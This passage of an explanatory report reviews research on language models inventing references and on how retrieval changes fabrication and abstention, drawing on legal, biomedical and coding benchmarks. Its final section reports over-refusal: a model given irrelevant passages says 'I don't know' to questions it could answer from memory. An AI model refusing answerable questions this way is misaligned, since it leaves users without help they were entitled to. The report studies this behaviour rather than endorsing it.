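When asked whether an invented term existed, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never answered yes, but when asked what the terms meant, it gave meanings for more than a third of them. Asking what a term means assumes that it exists, just as the lawyer's request assumes that five decisions exist, so it may help to ask first whether there are any. The table also shows that a larger model can do worse, as the larger Llama model did on meanings and places.

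A low rate of invention may reflect a general tendency to abstain rather than good judgement. Among the six widely used models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B abstained most on invented subjects, but they also tended to abstain more on common real ones. When Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions, they found that 17.2% still contained some other false or invented claim, usually about a related subject.

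Few people ask about entermolecule chemistry, so the test is useful mainly if it predicts how models treat real but obscure subjects. Jung and Gonen compared abstention rates over 64 combinations of model, question type and subject type. Rates on invented subjects had a correlation of 0.755 with rates on rare real subjects (those appearing no more than 15 times in the text collection) and 0.322 with rates on common ones. This is good evidence that models are about as likely to answer questions about obscure subjects as about imaginary ones. It doesn't show that they invent answers equally often, since an answer about a rare real subject can be right.

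### Familiar names

*entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes a result that Anthropic published in 2025 about what makes its model Claude 3.5 Haiku answer or decline. A signal to decline is active in the model by default. A familiar name activates patterns of internal activity called "known entity" features, which suppress the signal, and the model answers.

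Anthropic's researchers suggested that many hallucinations occur when this suppression happens when it shouldn't. For example, a judge's name might be familiar enough to switch off the signal even though the model has stored nothing about the judge's decisions on lifts. The lawyer's request could be even riskier, because "tenant", "rent" and "lift" are all familiar and the question contains no unknown name that might keep the signal active.

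Ferrando, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found related features using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate components. Strengthening some of these components while the model was answering made it refuse questions about entities it knew, and strengthening others made it invent details about unknown entities it would otherwise have declined to discuss. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the model's behavior changed when the researchers changed the components.

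The signal seems to track familiarity rather than accuracy. In the forum post's informal test, Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when it answered in Arabic. Changing the familiarity features affected that wrong answer too.

The evidence comes from a few models, all small or now old, and mostly from questions about named people and things. It doesn't show what share of invented references arises this way. Anthropic's method of tracing signals also doesn't cover how the model selects which parts of the prompt to attend to, so it may miss part of the mechanism.

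The code experiment fits the idea that a name only has to look ordinary for a model to invent an answer about it. Dasu and colleagues report that models caught misspelled package names 86% of the time but fabricated an answer 94% of the time when a fictional name was spelled correctly. One model credited an invented package to Microsoft. The fictional names, like the terms in PhantomBench, consist of common parts, which may be enough to make them look familiar. Neither experiment tested this by examining the models' internals.

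### Invented references in closed-book tests

The usual baseline for invented references is a 2023 study by William Walters and Esther Wilder. As Naser describes it, they had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked the 636 references by hand. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated, often with real authors' names on titles that nobody had published.

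Naser's audit of ten later models, from March 2026, found failure rates from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Haiku 4.5. With the more lenient pass mark, they ranged from 9.3% to 23.8%. These figures don't show that models have got worse since GPT-4, because Naser chose small and mid-sized models and used software to match references.

Naser also asked the models to explain the same topics without references, and none of the 3,030 responses contained a citation. Naser concludes that requests for citations cause the fabrication. But Naser had told the models in that condition not to cite specific papers, so the result shows only that they complied.

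A newer study, *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, covers larger models and tests one reference at a time. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed a reference from each of 69 passages from published biomedical papers and asked models to supply it. They searched four indexes for every title and reviewed possible matches by hand. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that they could not find. The rate ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a very small model. It was 35.3% among the five models released in 2026.

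In 50 of the 69 passages, the missing reference was already fabricated in the published paper. Some of those passages may describe a finding that no real paper reports, so the model would have no correct reference to give, which could raise the fabrication rate. The models rarely reproduced the original fabrication and usually made up a different one.

When a model named a real paper and gave a working identifier for it, the journal was right in 97.1% of references and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was right in only 51.7%. Typically the first author was correct and the co-authors were invented. This looks like a smaller case of getting the form of a reference right and the facts wrong, since a model can complete an author list with plausible surnames when it lacks the real ones. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced similar shares of these references, 77.6% and 76.6%, but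 Opus named the authors correctly in 78.7% of them and Sonnet in 28.7%. No model got every detail right in more than 54.6% of its responses.

### Rare topics, long lists and newer models

Rarity is the best-supported predictor of fabrication. Naser found a failure rate of 26.6% for references on language processing and AI, which the web covers heavily, and 50.1% for structural engineering. Some of that gap could come from the databases, if they cover engineering less well. Database coverage is a weaker explanation for the results of another study Naser cites, which covered only mental health. In that study, GPT-4o fabricated 6% of references on major depressive disorder and 28% to 29% on less visible conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. Every model in Naser's audit also failed more often when asked for recent work than for foundational work, by 12 to 24 percentage points.

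Well-known works also recur when different models answer the same request, while inventions tend to vary. Naser could match 16.5% of the titles that a single model produced, 87.4% of those that two models produced, and 95.6% of those that three or more produced. Asking several models is therefore a simple way to filter references, but it would also discard genuine but obscure works that only one model produced, and the decision the lawyer needs may be one of them.

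There is less evidence on list length. Ivgi and colleagues' results suggest that longer lists contain more inventions because models give the true items first, but neither Naser nor Topaz and colleagues varied the number of references they requested. Naser always asked for at least eight papers and told the models to cite only papers they were confident existed. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano supplied roughly half as many references as most of the other models and had the lowest failure rates under the strict pass mark. They may have stopped sooner when they ran short of real papers, or they may have known more. Models also invented references when Topaz and colleagues asked for only one at a time.

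Some newer models abstain more, but most models in the biomedical test almost never did. Claude Opus 4.8 declined in 52.1% of responses and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 14.9%. The other 24 models each declined in fewer than 3%, and most never declined. Abstention accounts for much of Opus 4.8's low fabrication rate. It fabricated references in 10.2% of all its responses, but in 21.3% of those where it supplied one. Sonnet 4.5, an older model that almost never declined, did so in 13.0%. The comparison is rough because the models did not all answer the same mix of passages, but it suggests that Opus 4.8 still answered some questions it should have declined.

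Newer models don't reliably invent fewer references. In Naser's audit, the strict failure rate fell from 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% for GPT-5-mini, but rose from 48.8% for Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% for Haiku 4.5. Under the lenient pass mark, the changes were smaller but in the same directions. Haiku 4.5 had the highest strict failure rate in the audit, yet the second-highest rate of declining in the biomedical test. This may be partly because the biomedical test asked it for one missing reference, while Naser asked it for at least eight.

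## How much retrieval reduces invention

Researchers can measure the effect of retrieval by giving one model the same questions with search on and with search off. Comparing two products is less reliable, because they may run on different models or decline different questions. In the most detailed single-model test, search removed about four-fifths of the faulty references, but many claims still went beyond their sources.

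### One model with search on and off

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) ran that test on two models in *HALLUHARD*. They wanted harder questions than existing benchmarks offered, because GPT-5-thinking with search already answered 95.1% of SimpleQA's questions correctly. Roughly 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers may be wrong, so the model had almost no room to improve.

HalluHard has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Half of the research questions come from papers with more than 1,000 citations and half from papers with 5 to 30. A second language model wrote a follow-up question as the user after each of the first two answers, so every conversation had three answers. Except in coding, the prompts included an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim.

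To grade each answer, software extracted the cited claims and sampled up to five. A judge model, GPT-5-mini, searched for each cited source and read its full text where it could, including PDFs. It checked whether the reference was real and correct in every detail, and whether the source fully supported the claim. A claim that failed either check counted as a hallucination, so the rate combines nonexistent works, wrong details and unsupported claims. In coding, where citations are rare, the judge flagged the whole answer if the code installed, imported or called something that doesn't exist.

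Fan and colleagues tested 15 model configurations without search and repeated the test with search for two of them. They left Google's Gemini out of the search test because the judge could not open the links it returned, and they left out the open-weight models because those had no built-in search. To save money, they graded conversations from only 100 opening questions in each of the three fields with citations. The table shows the hallucination rates for the two models tested both ways.

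| Field | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research papers | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Coding | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved the average rate of failed claims for Opus 4.5 and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2-thinking. Opus 4.5 with search had the lowest average of any configuration, yet about 30% of its claims still failed. At that rate, only 17% of answers with five claims would be free of errors if errors were independent. Errors probably cluster in particular answers, so the true share should be higher.

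The rate rose slightly with search in two cases, but neither rise is good evidence that search did harm. GPT-5.2's two-point rise on legal questions could easily be noise, since its rate without search was 28.8% at low reasoning effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. The 3.3-point rise for Opus 4.5 in coding, measured on 600 answers, could also be chance.

Still, GPT-5.2-thinking showed no measurable improvement in law, possibly because 200 of the legal questions came from an earlier set that includes bar exam questions, which often depend on well-known rules and cases that a model can cite from parametric memory. A lawyer's question about lifts and commercial rent is more obscure, so search might help more.

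The setup may also favor search a little, because the judge fails any reference it can't verify on the web. A page that the model found by searching should be easier for the judge to find than an obscure paper that the model remembered correctly.

Longer conversations made the problem worse in the three fields with citations. Fan and colleagues think this is partly because models build on their own earlier mistakes. In the research conversations without search, 4% to 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later. A lawyer who asks a follow-up question may get the same bad citation twice, which could make it look more reliable. In coding, the error rate fell over the conversation as the questions became narrower.

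### Real references and unsupported claims

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report the two kinds of failure separately. The last column of this table shows the number of claims whose reference was sound but did not support them, calculated by subtracting the faulty references from all the failed claims.

| Configuration | Faulty reference | Claim not supported | Either failure | Sound reference, claim not supported |
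|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | 28.1% | 73.8% | 75.3% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 52.6% | 46.2% |
| Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 83.9% | 84.0% | 45.4% |
| Opus 4.5, search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 29.6% | 22.6% |

Both models gave far fewer faulty references with search. For GPT-5.2-thinking, that drop accounts for almost all of the improvement. The share of its claims with a sound reference that did not support them barely changed, from about 47% without search to about 46% with it.

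Search made GPT-5.2-thinking's claims somewhat more accurate. Among its claims with sound references, the share that lacked support fell from 66% to 49%, because more of its references were sound. But someone who checked only whether each reference existed would have accepted about as many unsupported claims as before. For Opus 4.5, the same share fell much further, from 74% to 24%.

Fan and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from what the two models cited. GPT more often found research papers, many of which are available mainly as PDFs. The models could not open PDFs from links in search results, so they may have had to describe a paper from its abstract or a short excerpt. Claude cited many more encyclopedic pages, which it could read in full. Part of its advantage may therefore come from choosing easier sources, and a researcher might prefer a research paper to an encyclopedic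 page.

The column of faulty references overstates fabrication, because it also counts real papers cited with one wrong detail. The figures for support are less certain than those for references. In a check of about 120 claims from ten answers, the judge matched the consensus of two human graders on 97.0% of references but 87.9% of decisions about support, where the graders agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. That error rate could shift the support figures by several points, but it is unlikely to explain a fall from 84% to 30%.

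### Scientific references from a fixed index

A designer can prevent invented references more directly by letting the model cite only what the system has retrieved. In *OpenScholar*, Asai, He and colleagues (2024) built such a system on 45 million open-access papers. It also gathers papers from web search and Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research. A second model then reranks the passages, and the generator receives the best ten when a question needs several papers. The generator drafts an answer, criticizes it, searches again if something is missing and finally checks its citations.

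For comparison, Asai and colleagues asked models without retrieval to answer questions and list the titles of the papers they had used. They then checked whether the papers existed.

| System | Papers cited per answer, computer science | Share nonexistent | Papers cited per answer, biomedicine | Share nonexistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no retrieval | 5.20 | 92.1% | 5.58 | 97.6% |
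| Llama 3.1 70B, no retrieval | 6.14 | 78.1% | 6.98 | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o, no retrieval | 5.74 | 78.7% | 5.24 | 94.8% |
| OpenScholar 8B | 9.65 | 0% | 6.25 | 0% |

The paper's abstract gives GPT-4o's range as 78% to 90%, which does not match the 94.8% in its detailed results.

OpenScholar cited no invented papers because each of its citations is a number that refers to a retrieved passage, so its reference list can contain only papers that the search returned. A legal tool built the same way could not list a decision missing from its collection, but it could still cite a real decision for a rule that the court never stated.

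Asai and colleagues measured that second problem with a score called citation F1. It combines the share of statements backed by their citations with the share of citations that back the statement they are attached to, and a perfect score is 100. Adding retrieved passages to GPT-4o's prompt raised its score on computer science questions from 0.1 to 31.1, and the full OpenScholar process raised it to 39.5. The citations could therefore fall far short of supporting the text even if every reference was real.

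The closed-book score may be slightly too low, because the evaluators checked only the abstract of each real paper, and the supporting sentence may have been in the body. But even a generous correction would leave the score low, since more than three-quarters of the papers GPT-4o cited in computer science did not exist.

The answers improved less than the citations. GPT-4o's correctness score on the computer science questions rose from 45.0 to 52.4 with plain retrieval and to 57.7 with the full process. On another set of questions, each about a single paper, plain retrieval lowered its score from 21.2 to 18.3. That score measures overlap with the wording of a reference answer, so a correct answer in different words could lose points.

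Search quality also made a large difference. When Asai and colleagues removed the second ranking step, citation F1 fell from 47.9 to 28.2 for the small OpenScholar model and from 39.5 to 22.9 for GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 8B did better with ten passages than with five, but its answers and citations got worse as the number rose above ten.

Asai later ran the computer science questions on GPT-5 for the journal Nature. Human Progress reports that GPT-5 scored 55% with web access and lower without it, while OpenScholar scored 57% and human experts scored 54%. This is another comparison of one model with search on and off, although Asai was also OpenScholar's lead author.

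### Tools that return only real records

Databases can reduce errors in a reference's details as well. In *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, Szeider (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 vague descriptions of 104 computer science papers, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025", and asked for full references. Szeider tested three methods: the model searched the web, searched the DBLP database and wrote out the reference itself, or picked a DBLP record that software copied directly into a file. Szeider ran the experiment three times and averaged the results.

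| Outcome | Web search | DBLP, model writes the reference | DBLP, software copies the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right paper, all details correct | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
| Right paper, some details missing | 16.4% | 36.5% | 0% |
| Wrong details | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Nothing found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

The wrong details from web search looked plausible. For instance, the model changed the author Ma'mon Abu Hammad to "Manal Abu Hammad" and made up page numbers it could not find. Neither DBLP method produced such errors, but when the model wrote the reference itself, it often left out the DOI, volume or page numbers. Having software copy the record fixed that.

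However, the test gave the database a large advantage. Szeider drew all 104 papers from DBLP, so DBLP always held the right answer, while the model using web search had to find each paper on the open web. The results don't show what the model would do with a database that lacked the paper. Even with this advantage, about 15% of the references were to a real paper the user had not meant. A vague description can fit several records, so the model can choose the wrong one even when the index is complete.

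Models that search the web still make citation errors when they are given a clear description of the paper. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the titles and first authors of 931 papers and made them search the web. The references had nine fields, such as authors, year and page numbers. The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the references were right in every field. When the models revised their references against publishers' records in a separate step, the share of fully correct references rose to 78.3%.

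The models did 27.7 percentage points worse on recent papers than on famous ones. Rao and Callison-Burch take this as evidence that models still rely heavily on parametric memory even when they can search. But they did not run the models without search, and recent papers may be harder to find on the web.

In Rao and Callison-Burch's experiment, GPT-5's accuracy on AI papers fell from 59.7% for those published in 2025 to 34.6% for those published in 2026. Its training knowledge ended in October 2024, so it should have remembered neither group. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute the fall to how recently search engines had indexed the papers. Indexing delays could also explain part of the larger gap, so the experiment can't show how much the models depended on memory.

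### Legal research products

Sellers of legal research tools have made strong claims for retrieval. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) at Stanford and Yale tested three such products with 202 publicly preregistered questions. The questions covered general legal research, law that varied by place or time, simple facts about cases, and false premises.

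The researchers read every answer themselves and counted it as hallucinated if it contained false information or cited a source that did not support it. They counted it as incomplete if the product declined to answer, failed to address the question or gave a correct answer without citations. The last column leaves out incomplete answers and shows what share of the rest was hallucinated.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, without incomplete answers |
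|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 46% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had similar error rates per question, but Lexis+ AI gave more than three times as many accurate answers. Ask Practical Law AI searched only articles written by the company's own lawyers, which helps explain why it gave so many incomplete responses.

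Most of the errors that Magesh and colleagues describe involve real sources. Westlaw's product cited a Supreme Court case, *Robers v. United States*, for the opposite of what the court had decided. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case decided by a different judge. The search had probably matched the name of the plaintiff, William Luther. A link to the case would work even though the answer was false.

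The products also made some things up. Westlaw's product quoted a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules. Magesh and colleagues, writing in 2024, also mention a report that Lexis+ AI had cited cases from 2025.

Westlaw's higher error rate probably comes partly from its longer answers, which averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained even one false statement. If Lexis+ AI wrote 350-word answers and made mistakes at its usual rate per word, roughly 31% of its answers would contain an error, still below Westlaw's 44%.

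### Different models, questions and prompts

Magesh and colleagues also ran their questions on GPT-4 without retrieval, and it hallucinated more often than any of the three products. This is weaker evidence for retrieval than a test that switches search on and off in the same model. Westlaw's product appears to use GPT-4, but LexisNexis had published little about how its product worked. The researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", while the products were free to decline. The instruction was meant to make GPT-4's answers comparable, but it probably also raised GPT-4's error rate per question.

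Comparing results from different sets of questions can be far more misleading. An earlier study found that general-purpose models hallucinated on 58% to 82% of legal queries. Those queries were different from the ones that produced the 17% rate for Lexis+ AI, so retrieval may not explain the whole difference.

The choice of questions can affect hallucination rates much more than search does. According to Fan and colleagues, OpenAI's tests of its GPT-5 models without browsing found hallucination rates as low as about 1% on LongFact, a benchmark of long answers on well-documented topics. On HalluHard, also without search, the GPT-5 models released at the same time had average rates of 65% to 85%. OpenAI ran the LongFact tests on its own models and academic researchers ran the HalluHard tests, but the main difference is that HalluHard's questions cover obscure material and require a citation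 for every claim. A developer that reported only its result with browsing on easy questions could make search look like a complete solution.

An early comparison of medical chatbots has the same weakness as other tests of whole products. Aljamaan and Malki (2024) gave six chatbots ten medical prompts and asked for ten references each time. They scored each reference on six bibliographic details and its relevance to the prompt, with higher scores for more errors. ChatGPT 3.5 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot both scored 11, Perplexity scored 7, and the research tools Elicit and SciSpace both scored 1. Google's Bard supplied no references.

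This was encouraging evidence for tools that search scholarly papers, but the products differed in their models, sources and instructions as well as in retrieval. Bing could search the web but did no better than ChatGPT 3.5. Access to search evidently mattered less than what the product searched and how it used the results. Relevance was the most common problem overall, affecting 61.6% of the 500 references, while 33.8% had a faulty title.

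### Supplied examples and withheld answers

A system can make fewer errors because retrieval gives it real examples to use, or because it answers fewer questions. Multiplying two rates helps to separate these effects:

errors per question = coverage × errors per answer

A model that answers fewer questions makes fewer errors per question asked, even if the answers it gives are no more accurate, as with the system that abstained at random on half its questions.

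Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17% of questions and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research on 33%, mostly because Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers more often. Among complete answers, the two Thomson Reuters products had nearly equal hallucination rates. If Ask Practical Law AI had given complete answers as often as Westlaw's product, with no change in their accuracy, it would have hallucinated on about 34% of questions. The advantage of Lexis+ AI came from more accurate answers, since it gave complete answers more often than either product and a smaller share of them contained errors.

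Some products have lower error rates than GPT-4 partly because they answer less often. Magesh and colleagues found that Westlaw's product and Ask Practical Law AI answered fewer questions than GPT-4, but that their answers were not significantly more trustworthy. The calculation is approximate because the "incomplete" group includes correct answers without citations, which are not abstentions.

For the 22 questions with a false premise, the researchers also counted a refusal as correct if it said that no relevant sources had been found. Accuracy was highest on this group of questions.

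For scientific references, retrieval reduces invention mainly by supplying real examples. OpenScholar's small model named more papers per answer in computer science than any closed-book model and invented none, so it did not improve by leaving references out. In Szeider's test, better sources reduced abstention. The share of papers the model failed to find fell from 30.1% with web search to under 2% with DBLP, while the share of fully correct references rose.

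HalluHard's results are harder to divide in this way. Its hallucination rate covers only the claims a model made, so an abstention lowers the rate only if the withheld claim was more likely to fail than the others. The large fall in faulty references suggests that the models copied real ones from their search results. But some of the fall could have come from models leaving out references they couldn't find, and the published rates don't show how often that happened.

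Fan and colleagues studied abstention in a separate experiment with 350 short questions. Some questions were about real but little-known artworks and research papers, and others were about works the researchers had made up. The models tended to abstain on the invented works and give wrong answers about the obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that a real work leaves a few traces in the training text, enough to prompt a guess. If so, a lawyer may need retrieval most for a real but obscure decision, because a model trained on a few traces of the case is less likely to abstain.

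## What the model does when the retrieved text lacks the answer

A search for decisions about lifts and commercial rent may return ten passages that don't answer the lawyer's question. The model can then abstain, answer from what it learned in training, or construct an answer from the passages anyway. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether retrieved documents make abstention more or less common. Much of the conflict seems to arise because the questions were unanswerable for different reasons.

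### Sufficient context

Joren and colleagues call context sufficient if it has enough information for a definite and plausible answer. Suppose the question is which country Ali lives in, and the context mentions only that Ali lives in Paris. This context is insufficient, because there is a Paris in France and one in Texas. If it adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient, since no train runs there from Texas.

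A plausible answer has to be the right kind of thing, in this case a country, but it doesn't have to be true. Joren and colleagues chose this rule so that software could judge sufficiency while a system is running, when nobody yet knows the right answer. Sufficient context can therefore lead to a false answer. If one of the lawyer's search results is a web page describing an invented decision, the context may well be sufficient, and a model that repeats the decision has followed its source.

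The definition also doesn't account for what the model remembers, so a model can be right when its context is insufficient. The larger models that Joren and colleagues tested answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. Some of those questions had only two possible answers, so the model may have guessed correctly. In others, the context supplied part of the answer and the model filled in the rest. One question asked who first voiced the character in the series that includes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The context called it a video game and named Walt Disney as the voice of Mickey Mouse, but the model had to infer that the game belonged to the Mickey Mouse series.

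Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label about 1,450 questions from three datasets as having sufficient or insufficient context. On 115 difficult examples, its labels matched human labels 93% of the time.

### Abstention before and after retrieval

The best-known figures are for three models released in 2024. When the models were given documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any context may make a model more confident.

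A fall in abstention isn't a fault in itself. A model that abstains on every question is useless, and the purpose of retrieval is to let it answer some of them. The overall rate depends on how often the search succeeds as well as on how the model behaves:

abstention rate = S × a + (1 − S) × b

Here *S* is the share of questions with sufficient context, *a* is the abstention rate on those questions, and *b* is the abstention rate on the rest. In a set of 115 human-labelled questions, *S* was 54.8%. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on 1.6% of the questions with sufficient context and 50.0% of the others, or 23.5% overall. If a better search engine raised *S* to 80%, the overall rate would fall to 11.3% even if *a* and *b* stayed the same. Researchers therefore have to look at *a* and *b* separately to find out whether a model abstains when it should.

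| Model | Sufficient: right | Sufficient: abstained | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: right | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8% | 4.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
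| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

All five models abstained far more often when the context was insufficient, so they could partly detect when information was missing. They still gave wrong answers to between 15% and 40% of those questions. Only 52 questions had insufficient context, so each one changes a rate by about two percentage points. On the three larger datasets, Joren and colleagues found that models given insufficient context tended to answer wrongly more often than they abstained, especially when a question required several facts.

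The three headline pairs are harder to interpret, because Joren and colleagues don't name the dataset they come from. A caption links Gemini's 100% to FreshQA, a set of questions about facts that change over time. But their other FreshQA results imply that Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered about 64% of those questions correctly when given documents, so it could not also have abstained on 52% of them. The figures after retrieval would fit if they covered only the questions with insufficient context, but then the rates before and after retrieval would describe different sets of questions.

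Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma's rate of wrong answers rose from 10.2% with no context to 66.1% with insufficient context. However, the 10.2% figure covers all the questions, while the 66.1% figure covers only those the supplied text was insufficient to answer, which may have been harder to begin with.

Joren and colleagues also ran a better-controlled comparison on Mistral 7B, a small model. They used nearly the same prompt with and without documents, and both times told the model to reply "I don't know" if it was uncertain.

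| Dataset | Documents | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musique | No | 6.6% | 29.8% | 63.6% |
| Musique | Yes | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% |
| HotpotQA | No | 32.0% | 7.6% | 60.4% |
| HotpotQA | Yes | 46.6% | 9.2% | 44.2% |

On Musique, whose questions require two to four facts, abstention fell by 18 points, but right answers rose by 22 points and wrong answers fell slightly. On HotpotQA, abstention rose a little. Neither result suggests that documents simply make a model overconfident, although Mistral gave many wrong answers in every condition.

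### Questions that nobody can answer

All of those questions had answers, so a successful search could always make abstention unnecessary. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, instead tested questions for which abstention was always correct. Working at Apple and Duke University, they assembled 1,188 questions, about half of them unanswerable for one of three reasons:

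- nobody knows the answer ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?");
- the question rests on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?");
- the question leaves out something essential ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state).

The researchers matched unanswerable questions with answerable ones of similar length and subject, then ran nine models with and without a tool for searching Wikipedia. A model could search up to ten times per question. Requests for clarification and noncommittal partial answers also counted as abstentions.

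Xie and colleagues report that search raised correct answers by 24.0% and lowered correct abstentions by 12.8%, both in relative terms. Their printed averages show a gain of 13.3 percentage points and a loss of 7.0. The loss should be 5.9 points, because the nine models' abstention rates without search average 53.6%, not the printed 54.7%. Most of that loss comes from one model.

| Model | Correct answers, no search | Correct answers, search | Correct abstentions, no search | Correct abstentions, search | Change in abstentions (points) |
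|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.5% | 71.7% | 53.5% | 47.6% | −5.9 |
| o4-mini | 62.5% | 73.2% | 52.3% | 49.2% | −3.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 62.2% | 72.5% | 50.0% | 50.5% | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 60.7% | 72.1% | 52.8% | 52.5% | −0.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 62.2% | 72.8% | 53.3% | 51.2% | −2.1 |
| Hermes3-3B | 35.0% | 54.2% | 60.8% | 27.5% | −33.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 43.3% | 64.2% | 53.5% | 49.1% | −4.4 |
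| Llama-3.3-70B | 59.8% | 71.3% | 52.0% | 48.5% | −3.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 56.1% | 67.5% | 54.1% | 53.2% | −0.9 |

Hermes3-3B, a small model, lost 33.3 points. The other eight models lost about 2.5 points on average and gained 12.6 points in correct answers. The 2.5-point loss is also small compared with the grading errors, since the model that graded the responses agreed with people 84% of the time. However, errors that affected both conditions equally would cancel out.

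With search, the eight models' correct abstentions fell by about four points on questions that left out a detail and by a similar amount on questions with false premises, but rose by 0.4 points on questions whose answer nobody knew. Even without search, the models abstained on only about 27% of questions with missing details, like the one about Georgia, so search made a large existing weakness slightly worse.

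### More searches and negative evidence

As Xie and colleagues raised the limit on o4-mini's searches from zero to 19, its correct abstentions fell. Its correct answers improved sharply with the first search and levelled off at around seven searches. The researchers also compared o4-mini and GPT-4o-mini with o4-mini-deep-research, an agent that searches in many steps and writes a long report with citations. The agent had the highest rate of correct answers of the three and the lowest rate of correct abstentions.

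GPT-4o-mini also abstained less often on an unanswerable question if the earlier questions in the conversation had been answerable. If they had been unanswerable, its abstention rate stayed stable or rose slightly. A lawyer who has just received several good answers may therefore be more likely to get an invented one when the sources don't answer the next question.

Some retrieved passages state that a question has no known answer or that its premise is false. Xie and colleagues call these negative evidence. They used a language model to classify the passages retrieved for unanswerable questions, then grouped the questions by the mix of evidence in their passages. Six models abstained on 16% to 20% of questions when the passages contained only misleading support for an answer, and on 89% to 99% when the passages contained only negative evidence.

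Those rates may exaggerate the effect of the passages. A famous unsolved problem is likely to have pages explaining that it is unsolved, and a model may have already learned that in training. For each question, Xie and colleagues also added ten synthetic documents with negative evidence to the collection, but correct abstentions rose by only 3.6 points. They suggest that the new documents ranked too low to be retrieved, or that the existing ones outnumbered them.

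Negative evidence made up only 13% to 22% of the passages retrieved for unanswerable questions. It is probably even rarer for the lawyer, because courts seldom say that no other court has ruled on broken lifts. The lawyer's system usually has to infer the gap from a search that finds no such ruling.

### Abstaining on questions the model could answer

Documents can also make a model abstain too often. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, gave small open models ten passages, none of which supported the correct answer. They estimated what each model knew by asking it every question repeatedly without documents. The table shows the results for Qwen-2.5-7B per 100 questions, calculated from the rates they report.

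| Documents supplied | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 | 57.3 | 2.7 |
| Ten irrelevant passages | 10.7 | 53.0 | 36.3 |
| One useful passage and nine irrelevant ones | 86.3 | 13.7 | 0 |

With ten irrelevant passages, abstentions rose from 2.7% to 36.3%, but wrong answers fell by only about four points. Right answers fell by almost as much as abstentions rose. About half of the abstentions were over-refusals, on questions that the model should have been able to answer from parametric memory, and it abstained on 35.5% of all such questions. For example, a lawyer might ask about a well-known decision that the model could name correctly, and get "I don't know" because the search returned the wrong passages.

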